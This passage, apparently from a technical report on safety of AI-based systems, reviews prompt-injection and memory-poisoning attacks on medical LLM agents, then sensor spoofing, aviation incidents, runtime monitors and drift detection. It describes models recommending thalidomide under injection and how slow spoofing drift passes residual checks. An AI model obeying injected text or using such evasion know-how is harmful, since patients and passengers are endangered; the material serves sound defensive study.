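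Larger models did little better in a small follow-up. With a refined attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, and newer models have replaced all of these. The attacker also needed considerable access to alter messages on their way to the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. The results don't show how often an instruction hidden in a web page or a medical record would work.

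### False records without instructions

Some hostile text contains false statements rather than instructions. Many AI agents store notes from earlier conversations and retrieve the relevant ones later, so a single false note can affect many future answers. Unlike poisoned training data, a false note leaves the model unchanged. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 false statements to an agent's stored notes, three for each of 120 test questions. They made up 1.2% of the notes and were worded like ordinary conversation. The share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

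The memory system screened every note with a content filter before storing it. In a separate test, the filter caught 83% of hidden instructions. It refused none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that no filter of this kind could do much better, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one, and telling them apart generally requires knowledge from outside the text. For example, a filter can't tell from the sentence "the patient takes 5 mg daily" whether the dose is really 10 mg.

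The remaining defence was to rank notes by their source. Leaving out some minor terms, the system gives each note a score of

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

Similarity is how closely the note matches the question, from 0 to 1 in this example. Trust depends only on how the note arrived: it is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages. With the default weights for similarity (wₛ = 0.60) and trust (wₜ = 0.15), an untrusted note outranks a trusted one if its similarity is more than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175 higher. The false notes reused the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by about 0.32 over the trusted notes, so the default ranking had no measurable effect.

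Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the required advantage to 0.544. That kept out many of the false notes, but it also kept out true notes from untrusted sources. For example, an untrusted note might answer the question almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.9, while a trusted note is barely relevant, at 0.4. The untrusted note scores 0.405 and the trusted note scores 0.425, so the trusted note ranks higher despite being less relevant. The table gives the share of correct answers in three tests.

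| What came from untrusted sources | No ranking by source | Default weights | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false statements | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The false statements and many harmless, irrelevant notes | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| The true answers, with no attack | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The 70% figure looks better than it should, because the ranking also removed irrelevant notes that might have distracted the model. In the last test, the ranking removed every note that contained an answer. The agent usually said that it didn't know, which is safer than a confident error. But if a clinic's system treated patients' messages as untrusted, it might never retrieve a patient's own report of a penicillin allergy.

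Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering that text's score. True notes from these sources could still be retrieved, and false ones couldn't fill all the space. Nobody has tested this design yet, and it would still let in some false notes.

### What each defence can do

Checking the source of a record can show who supplied it, so a system can reject a laboratory result that didn't come from the laboratory, but the check can't show whether a result is correct. A record's source information can also get lost. If an agent summarises an untrusted web page and stores the summary as its own note, any false claim on the page that is repeated in the summary may now appear to come from a trusted source.

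Separating data from instructions addresses a different problem. A clinical agent could plan its steps from the doctor's request alone, then read a referral letter only to fill in details such as a date of birth. An instruction hidden in the letter couldn't add a step, such as sending the record to another address. But a false dose in the letter would still go into the patient's notes, because the agent is supposed to use that information. Separation would also have done little against the attack Lee and colleagues tested, where the hostile text was in the patient's own message.

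Limits on what an agent may do still work when its model is given false information. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends explicit permissions for each action, human approval at defined steps, restrictions on which tools an agent can use, and a way to reverse any consequential action. Prescribing software could block thalidomide for every patient whose record shows a pregnancy, regardless of the model's output. Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the doctor sees only the agent's summary of a falsified record, so the doctor should also see the original documents.

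Such limits can't prevent harm from advice that a patient can follow alone. In the simulated conversations, several injections promoted red ginseng, including to patients with cancer or bleeding, and people can buy it without a prescription. When a tool advises patients directly, someone would have to check the advice itself before the patient reads it.

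## Checking sensor data during operation

The hypothetical shuttle's sensors produce readings ten times a second while it is moving, so software has to check each one almost immediately. The route file arrives only once a night, and if it fails a check, the operator can keep the shuttle in the depot until someone has investigated. A sensor reading can be wrong because the sensor is faulty or because someone has fed it a false signal. A correct reading can also show a scene unlike anything in the training data, but detecting such scenes requires different methods.

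### Faults and the checks that find them

Range and age limits work the same way for sensor readings as for files. A rate limit rejects impossibly fast changes. A sensor can also send a message at fixed intervals, called a heartbeat, so that the computer notices when the messages stop. Other checks test whether a reading is physically possible or agrees with another sensor. The table includes lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, although the shuttle has only a camera and a radar.

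| Fault | Example | Check that could find it | What could get past the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | The radar reports 20 m in every reading as the shuttle approaches a parked car | Physical plausibility: the distance has to shrink | A value that sticks while the shuttle is standing still |
| Bias | A knock turns the camera, so every pedestrian appears half a metre too far left | Comparison with the radar | A bias smaller than the usual disagreement between the two |
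| Slow drift | Tyre wear makes the wheel sensors overstate the speed a little more each month | Comparison with another kind of speed sensor over a long distance | A similar drift in both sensors |
| Noise | Radar distances scatter by 2 m instead of 0.3 m | Limit on the scatter over the last second | A burst of noise that lasts for one or two readings |
| Dropout | The camera sends nothing for half a second | Heartbeat | A frozen camera that keeps sending its last image |
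| Delay | Images wait in a queue for half a second | Age limit | A late image with a wrong timestamp |
| Wrong timestamp | The camera's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead, so old images look new | Comparison of the sensors' clocks | An error in a clock that both sensors use |
| Spoofed satellite navigation | A transmitter shifts the shuttle's computed position into the next lane | Comparison with the movement of the wheels | A shift slow enough to look like ordinary error |
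| False lidar or camera signal | A projector casts the image of a person onto the road | Comparison with the radar | A matching false radar echo |

Range and rate limits take little computation but detect only large errors. A person running at 5 metres a second towards the shuttle, which travels at 8, would close the gap by 1.3 metres between readings. The rate limit therefore has to allow changes at least that large, and a constant bias of half a metre would never trigger it.

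Timestamps need their own check because age limits depend on them. In a vehicle moving at 8 metres per second, a camera clock that is 0.2 seconds ahead puts a standing pedestrian 1.6 metres from where the radar finds them, even if both sensors measure perfectly. Attackers may also shift the timing. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers such attacks.

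### Message authentication

Message authentication protects a reading as it travels from the sensor to the computer. Suppose the shuttle's radar and computer share a secret key. For each message, the radar calculates a short code from the key, the reading and a counter that goes up every time. The computer repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ or if it has already received that counter value. Someone who connects a device to the shuttle's wiring can't get the computer to accept a false distance or a replayed one without knowing the key.

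However, the radar calculates the code only after it has measured the distance. If an attacker sends a false echo, a working radar measures the wrong distance and attaches a valid code to it, so the reading is false even though nobody has altered the message.

An attacker may not need electronics to deceive a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes experiments in which flat mirrors redirected a lidar's laser pulses. The lidar received only its own pulses, but the mirrors could make objects appear or disappear in its data. These false readings led driving software to plan hazardous manoeuvres.

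Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) point out in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* that civilian satellite navigation signals are faint and generally carry no authentication. Authentication would make the signals harder to forge, but an attacker could still record genuine ones and rebroadcast them slightly late. Receivers calculate their position from arrival times, so the delay alone would produce a false position.

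### Interference with satellite navigation in aviation

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Airlines reported 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to IATA (2026), their trade association.

Some of that rise may come from better reporting. India began requiring airlines to report interference only in November 2023, and counted 1,951 cases over the next two years, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids this problem by using data that aircraft record automatically. In these data, losses of the GPS signal rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, with most of the increase since 2023 occurring in 2024. But these figures probably miss much of the spoofing,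 since a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for this dataset.

Pilots usually notice jamming of satellite navigation at once, but spoofing can shift an aircraft's displayed position without warning. The false position can also trigger a false "pull up" alarm or silence a real one, and the aircraft can broadcast it to other aircraft. These systems all take the position from the satellite receiver, so their agreement is not evidence that it is right. IATA therefore tells crews to compare the position with ground-based radio beacons, inertial sensors, air traffic control and the view outside. Receivers can also take more than 30 minutes to recover after interference.

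On 14 May 2026, a medical plane hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing four people. The accident did not involve AI. Funk (2026) reports in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that the US military was jamming GPS in the area and that the pilots had received a warning. The military stopped jamming at a controller's request, then resumed after the pilots said they could see the airport and would land visually. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) says the NTSB held jamming to be a factor.

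Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, thinks the Army was probably jamming GPS so that spoofing signals from its own tests would not mislead civilian aircraft. If so, the Army preferred jamming, which pilots would notice, to spoofing, which they might not.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Software can predict a reading from the previous ones and check how far the new reading is from the prediction. Suppose the shuttle was 20.8 metres from a standing pedestrian a tenth of a second ago. It has since moved 0.8 metres, so the predicted distance is 20.0 metres, but the radar measures 21.2. The difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, which allows for errors in both the radar and the prediction. The test squares the difference after dividing it by this standard deviation:

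((21.2 − 20.0) / 0.4)² = 3² = 9

If the errors follow a bell curve, a healthy radar gives a value above 6.63 only 1% of the time. Since 9 is above this limit, the software rejects the reading. The rate limit would have accepted it, because the measured distance changed by only 0.4 metres. The prediction test is stricter because it accounts for the shuttle's own movement.

At ten readings a second, a healthy radar would fail this test about once every ten seconds. The software should therefore tolerate a single failure but treat several in a row as a fault. If the errors are independent, three failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 28 hours of driving.

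The result also depends on the standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the developers had set it at 0.8 metres to reduce false alarms, the same reading would have scored 2.25 and passed.

A failed test shows that the reading and the prediction disagree, but not which is wrong. Suppose the radar has been tracking a parked car 20 metres ahead and a child steps out at 12 metres. The new distance fails the test badly, yet it is correct. Discarding it could be fatal, so the shuttle should start braking for any unexpectedly short distance while it waits for more readings. The Uber vehicle in Tempe withheld braking for a second in case the alarm was false.

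### A false drift in small steps

Suppose the shuttle also has a satellite receiver. Ten times a second, the software takes its last estimate of the shuttle's position, adds the movement measured by the wheels and a gyroscope, and compares the result with the satellite position. If the difference passes the test, the software corrects its estimate by a fifth of the difference. The standard deviation is again 0.4 metres.

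An attacker now shifts the satellite position sideways by 5 centimetres per reading. The estimate follows, but lags behind, so the difference grows until a fifth of it equals the attacker's step:

0.2 × difference = 0.05 m, so the difference levels off at 0.25 m

The test value is then (0.25 / 0.4)², or about 0.39, far below 6.63. After ten seconds, the satellite position is 5 metres wrong and the estimate is 4.8 metres wrong, but every reading has passed. An error of 0.29 metres may be enough to take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road, according to an analysis cited in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026).

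This calculation leaves out random noise. With noise, about 2.6% of readings would fail instead of 1%. That is two or three failures in ten seconds instead of one, and the software would probably ignore them.

A small, steady difference is easier to detect when the software averages several readings. If it averages the last 25 differences and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.08 metres. The 99% limit is then about 0.21 metres, and a steady difference of 0.25 metres exceeds it. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) uses a related test on the drift of a receiver's clock over several readings, and assumes that an attacker would adapt to it. The shuttle's attacker could adapt by slowing the drift in the satellite position to 1 centimetre per reading. The average difference would then be 0.05 metres,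 which is below the limit, but the satellite position would still be 5 metres wrong after 50 seconds.

### What an independent sensor adds

The drift works because each prediction starts from an estimate that the false signal has already moved. The shuttle could also keep a second estimate by dead reckoning, using only the wheels and gyroscope and never correcting it with the satellite position. Dead-reckoning errors grow with distance. If their standard deviation is 1% of the distance travelled, the drift of 5 centimetres per reading would exceed the 99% limit after 23 readings, when the satellite position would be 1.15 metres wrong.

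The drift of 1 centimetre per reading would never reach the limit, because the false shift is only 1.25% of the distance travelled, too close to the normal error of dead reckoning. To detect this drift, the shuttle needs a sensor whose error doesn't grow, such as a camera that locates kerbs and buildings on a stored map. If the camera's position had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the difference between the camera and satellite positions would have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Any drift, however slow, would then reach the limit at about 1.3 metres. That is still too much for a narrow lane, so the shuttle might need a more accurate camera or to average the difference over a longer period.

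Sabir and colleagues compare the movement implied by satellite positions with the movement that onboard sensors measure. Their model uses the size of the disagreement, how fast it changes and whether that change is speeding up. On two of three sets of recorded driving data, it reached F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98. On one of them, it detected both switches from normal to false signals within four readings, but two switches are very little evidence. The method also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the onboard sensors.

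*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that checking that measurements are numerically consistent may not be enough, because attackers can exploit how software combines them. It proposes also checking whether the manoeuvre implied by the satellite data, such as a turn, matches what the camera shows.

How software uses the independent sensor matters. Nagata and colleagues attacked three programs that work out a vehicle's position by matching successive lidar scans. Their attack adds a false wall that moves back and forth, which makes the program match the wrong points. In simulation, it caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for an older attack that used a stationary wall. The attack also worked on the two programs that already combined lidar with an inertial sensor, which measures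 acceleration and rotation.

Nagata and colleagues kept the inertial estimate separate and compared it with the lidar estimate. In simulation, this method detected 97% of the attacks, and 96% of the alarms were correct. On a real road, where attacks are presumably rare, a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct. After an alarm, the vehicle ignores the lidar and relies on dead reckoning until the attack ends, which is safe only for a short distance.

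The attack also works outside simulation. In indoor tests with real equipment, it succeeded almost every time against all three programs. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that position errors in earlier tests on real vehicles exceeded 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane.

### Voting and shared causes

With three sensors, software can take the middle reading. If they measure 19.9, 20.1 and 35 metres, the middle reading is 20.1, and the faulty sensor has no effect. The vote fails only if at least two sensors are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of that is

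3p² − 2p³

If three sensors fail independently, each with probability 0.001, a majority vote among them fails with a probability of about 3 in a million. But suppose 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects all three at once. These shared failures alone have a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The vote would fail nearly 18 times as often as with independent failures, and adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would barely help.

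Rain or low sun would affect three identical cameras on the shuttle at the same time, and so would a fault in their shared power supply or clock. If all three fed the same detector, a gap in its training data could cause it to miss a person under an umbrella in every camera's images. A radar is less affected by rain and darkness, but it could still share the cameras' power supply and clock.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Neither accident involved AI. Each aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down if this angle was too high, but it used only one sensor at a time. In both accidents, that sensor gave falsely high readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

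Different checks would have caught the two faults. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, which Indonesian investigators traced to a faulty calibration. A range limit might have accepted many of these readings, but a comparison with the other sensor would have revealed the bias. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after takeoff. A plausibility check alone would have caught this fault, because no airliner reaches such an angle in normal flight.

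Boeing's revised software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't activate MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This comparison can't identify which sensor is wrong, but that isn't necessary here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

False sensor data can cause an accident even when a system has three sensors. In a 2008 accident that did not involve AI, one of the three units that supplied flight data on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent brief false spikes in the angle of attack. SIDC's *Single Event Upset* recounts that a design limitation let spikes about 1.2 seconds apart get through to the flight computers, which pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people.

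### The October 2025 A320 event

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records. AI played no part. The nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switch between flight-control computers, according to BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

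After analysing the event, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that strong radiation from the Sun "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, described a weakness in one type of flight-control computer running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, and SIDC puts the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000.

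This is the manufacturer's analysis, and investigators have not established the cause. The NTSB reports only that Airbus identified the software design as "a possible contributing factor", and describes the investigation as ongoing. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors space weather, found no burst of high-energy solar particles that day and considers a cosmic ray more likely. A cosmic ray would still fit Airbus's account of corrupted data, but not its emphasis on the Sun.

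High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that aircraft defend against this mainly by voting between computers, because a particle normally affects only one of them. Software can also protect the data. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and other developers stored three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the software could detect and restore a damaged copy.

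A solar storm makes bit flips more common in every computer at once, but two computers are unlikely to have the same flip at the same moment, so voting should still work. Daniels suspects, though he calls it a guess, that version L104 added a function that the other computers didn't cross-check, and that the software lacked enough protection of its own.

### False and missing signals in vehicle perception

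The shuttle has two sensors that can detect pedestrians, so a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between them. Suppose that on wet nights the camera misses 4% of pedestrians and the radar misses 5%, independently. If the shuttle brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses 0.2% of pedestrians (0.04 × 0.05). If it brakes only when both do, it misses 8.8%. Braking for either sensor causes more false stops and lets an attacker stop the shuttle by falsifying one signal. Requiring both sensors to agree lets an attacker hide a pedestrian by suppressing one signal.

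An attacker who can falsify two sensors at once could defeat even the stricter rule. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted false cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes, with matching camera images and lidar points. The detector accepted 342 of them (85.5%). The test simulated the sensor data and did not involve the lasers and transmitters that a real attack would need. The detector was based on PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar alone, so the result doesn't show how much the false images contributed. The accepted false pedestrians had a median confidence of 0.56, just above the threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would have rejected more than half of them, along with some real people.

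A false reading doesn't necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (2025) traces how an attack that hides an object from a lidar can lead to a collision. For this to happen, the vehicle has to give the lidar more weight than its other sensors, the attack has to continue without much interruption, and the hidden object has to be close.

Many driving systems combine their sensor data in a neural network, which sets how much weight each sensor gets. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems by disturbing either the camera images or the radar readings in recorded drives. Strong vertical blur lowered the average precision of both object detectors by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by less than 3%. In a system that estimates distances, mild vertical blur raised the average error by 251%,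 while removing 70% of the radar points raised it by less than 3%.

The 25% probably understates the effect of losing a camera. Vehicles in this dataset have six cameras, and Zhou and colleagues say they altered the images from the front one. They tried seven kinds of blur and a lens that distorts part of the image. At full strength, seven of these eight disturbances lowered one detector's score to almost the same value, between 0.270 and 0.272. A likely explanation is that the detector got nothing useful from the front images and that its remaining score came from the other five cameras.

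The small effect of losing radar points may be a warning sign that the system depends mostly on its camera. Zhou and colleagues explain that object detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar readings that match them. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the radar echo from that pedestrian may therefore have no effect. The shuttle's developers could test for this dependence by blacking out the camera images in recorded drives and counting how many pedestrians the system still detects.

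## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and drift, and responding safely

Sensor tests can't reveal that a clean, working camera has photographed a scene the detector can't handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that software can try to answer while a system is running. For each question, the table gives a monitor on the invented shuttle.

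| Monitor | Question | What it measures | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Is the shuttle inside its ODD? | Rain, light, speed and position, compared with written limits | A person in a carnival costume on a dry, well-lit street |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Does the image resemble the training images? | How far the image is from them in brightness, detail or other features | A person under an umbrella, if the detector misses such people despite many examples in training |
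| Error monitor | Is the detector's answer likely to be right? | The detector's confidence, or its agreement with other detectors | A person whom every detector confidently misses |

Passing one check does not mean passing the others. A detector may work well on an image unlike anything in its training data but fail on one that looks ordinary.

### Measured conditions against limits

An ODD monitor applies explicit rules, so engineers can test it and regulators can review it. The shuttle's monitor would raise an alarm if the rain gauge showed more than 10 mm an hour or the light fell below 5 lux. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes software that turns a written ODD into monitoring rules, which should keep the rules consistent with the ODD.

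The monitor can check only conditions that the system measures. Dario and colleagues studied a detector that finds the runway during landing, and its ODD required clear daylight. Their monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles because their data did not include the weather. Measurements can also be false. A spoofed satellite position could make the shuttle appear to be on a permitted street when it is on another one.

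A fixed rain limit of 10 mm treats 9.9 mm as safe and 10.1 mm as unsafe. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a more gradual method for automated valet parking. The method feeds conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed into a network of linked probabilities, which estimates how likely the object detector is to be right and how uncertain that estimate is.

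They also let software refine the ODD's limits from simulated drives, but a person should review the results because two of the published rules conflict. Under the same limits on light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it when rain is below a certain level. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain would meet the conditions of both rules, which would place it both inside and outside the ODD.

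The German Aerospace Center tested ODD monitoring in flight in October 2022, as described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The test used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi, with a detector for people on the landing site and mannequins in place of real people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

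The researchers labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 images they recorded. Across the sample, 74% of the detections were correct, and the detector found 51% of the mannequins. Among the images taken inside the ODD, 96% of the detections were correct, and the detector found 87% of the mannequins.

The improvement is large partly because six of the twelve flights broke the limits on purpose, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The result is good evidence that the limits were sensibly placed, but it doesn't show how much a monitor would help in ordinary service. Torens and colleagues also don't report how many correct results the monitor would have discarded, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins.

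### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution monitor needs a measure of how unusual an image is. Torens and colleagues calculate each training image's brightness, colour saturation, variation in pixel values, and proportion of edges. At run time, the monitor can flag any image with a property in the most extreme 1% of the training range. If the four properties were independent, it would flag about 4% of ordinary images.

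Checking each property separately misses odd combinations. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the way properties vary together. For two properties it is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ say how many standard deviations each property is from its training average, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose brighter images of the shuttle's route usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image two standard deviations above average on both properties has a d² of 4.4. An image equally bright but two standard deviations below average on edges, perhaps because of daytime fog, has a d² of 40. If the properties follow bell curves, only 1% of ordinary images exceed 9.2. Separate checks with 1% limits would have passed both images.

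However, brightness and edges are poor measures of an image's content, so a street with a horse in it can have normal values for all four properties. Many monitors therefore measure distance in the model's internal features, as some searches for poisoned images do. These features reflect content better, but if the network misclassifies a building with street art as a bus, as in Ryan and McDermid's example, the building's features may look typical of a bus and the monitor will accept the image.

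Dario and colleagues would class any monitor that uses internal features as an error monitor, because an unusual feature can come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor's output doesn't show which. The shuttle should slow down either way, so the distinction matters mainly afterwards, when the developers have to decide whether to collect more images or change the model.

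### Estimating whether the answer is right

The simplest error monitor uses the detector's own confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that about 900 of every 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Calibration is an average, though. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 detections came from dry streets, where 846 were correct, and 100 came from wet nights, where 54 were correct. The total is still 900, so the score is calibrated overall, but it is far too high on wet nights.

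Other monitors compare the answers of several separately trained models, or look for objects that vanish from one frame and return in the next. A missed pedestrian is the hardest error to catch because only detected objects get confidence scores. Dario and colleagues mention monitors that other researchers built specifically to detect missed traffic signs.

For their own test, Dario and colleagues recorded the runway detector's internal values for each correct detection in training. They grouped similar detections and noted the range of each value within a group. Their monitor flags any new detection whose values do not fit the ranges of any group.

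### Three monitors on one runway detector

The researchers ran all three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen. They counted the detector as wrong if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. It was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Wrong results rejected (% of all images) | Wrong results accepted (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
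|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues point out that the three monitors together removed about half of the errors (48%), but they rejected 40.8% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed 41% of the errors. A pilot who relied only on accepted images would still get a wrong result from more than one in six. The error monitor was clearly better than chance, while the other two were only slightly better.

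This is partly due to how the monitors were scored. A monitor should reject an image taken while the aircraft is outside its ODD, even if the detector happens to be right, but the test counts that rejection as a mistake. The out-of-distribution monitor was also deliberately simple. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

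The out-of-distribution monitor did much better when the researchers damaged the images. With the strongest random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected every one of them. The error monitor caught the detector's errors on only 4.7% of all images, probably because the noise disturbed the internal values it depends on. The ODD monitor could not have helped, because noise in an image doesn't change the aircraft's position. But with the mildest noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 99.8% of images, even though the detector was right on more than two-thirds of them.

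A monitor that detects one kind of blur may miss another. Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the drone's lens for one flight. The blurred images scored at most 0.01 for edges and the others at least 0.1, so a threshold between those values would separate them perfectly. Dario and colleagues used the same four properties, but under a moderate frosted-glass effect the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only 6 of those 38.6 percentage points.

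Reported gains from new monitors also need careful interpretation, because loosely controlled comparisons can exaggerate them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new warning signal for systems that learn by trial and error and found no added benefit in a tightly controlled comparison. The looser pilot study suggested a gain in AUC about ten times as large as the main study did.

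### False alarms per hour

The shuttle's detector processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames would raise 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

The shuttle could be set to respond only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur 36,000 × 0.001³ times an hour, or about once in 28,000 hours. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused one false alarm will often cause the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the following frame. The 36 false alarms an hour would then come in about 18 bursts, and a quarter of the bursts would last for at least three frames. The shuttle would respond to about 4.5 false alarms an hour, one-eighth of the original number.

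Waiting for two more frames adds 0.2 seconds, or 1.6 metres of travel. The delay is longer if the monitor misses some frames. A monitor that randomly flags half the frames of an unfamiliar scene needs 14 frames on average to produce three alarms in a row, but only two to produce one. The shuttle travels 9.6 metres in those 12 extra frames, almost half of the 20 metres at which it has to detect people. Counting alarms within a short window, whether or not they are consecutive, as Pai's sign detector counts its hits, would tolerate missed frames better.

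If the shuttle meets one unfamiliar scene in 50 hours, 4.5 false alarms an hour amounts to 225 for each real one. False alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns and lead operators to ignore alerts, according to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Drift

The monitors described so far check a single frame or moment. Drift happens over weeks or months, and each image along the way may look normal. Either the inputs or the correct answer for a given input can change, and the two kinds of drift need different tests.

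Winter changes the shuttle's inputs. Suppose dry days fall from 70% to 55% of operation, wet days and dry nights each rise to 18%, and wet nights rise from 3% to 9%. With the miss rates from the original forecast, the overall rate becomes

0.55 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 0.3% + 0.18 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 4% = 0.559%

This is nearly twice the 0.295% of the forecast, though the detector is no worse in any of the four conditions.

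The right answer for an input can change while the inputs themselves stay the same, and comparing inputs cannot reveal this kind of change. Suppose the shuttle also has a model that predicts whether someone at the kerb will step into the road. If a school opens on the other side, people who look the same and stand in the same place may cross far more often. Similarly, if a hospital starts to treat infections earlier, patients with the same blood results may develop sepsis less often than in the prediction model's training data.

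Developers detect changes in inputs by comparing recent data with a reference window, which is earlier data they have accepted as normal. They can use the same distance measures that compare a dataset with its operating conditions. For a single property, comparing averages is often enough. Suppose the brightness of the shuttle's images averages 0.50 per trip in the reference window, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between trips. If brightness hasn't changed, the average of 25 independent trips should be within about 0.05 of that value 99% of the time. With 100 trips, the margin shrinks to about 0.026, but collecting the data takes four times as long.

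The test's result also depends on the reference data. A test against data from July will raise an alarm every December. If the reference is updated as new data arrive, a slow change may never trigger the test, much as a slow false drift in a satellite-navigation position can pass a check against the last estimate.

A sequential test adds up small differences over time instead of waiting for a full window. One common version, called CUSUM, updates a running total each day:

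S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

z is the day's difference from the reference average, in standard deviations, and the alarm sounds when S passes 5. On normal days S keeps falling back towards zero. If the average rises by one standard deviation, S grows by about half a point a day, so the alarm comes after roughly ten days. A rule that judges each day alone, with a limit of three standard deviations, would take 44 days on average to detect the same rise. It would also raise slightly more false alarms, about one every 740 days compared with one every 930. These figures assume that days are independent, but wet days tend to come in spells, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

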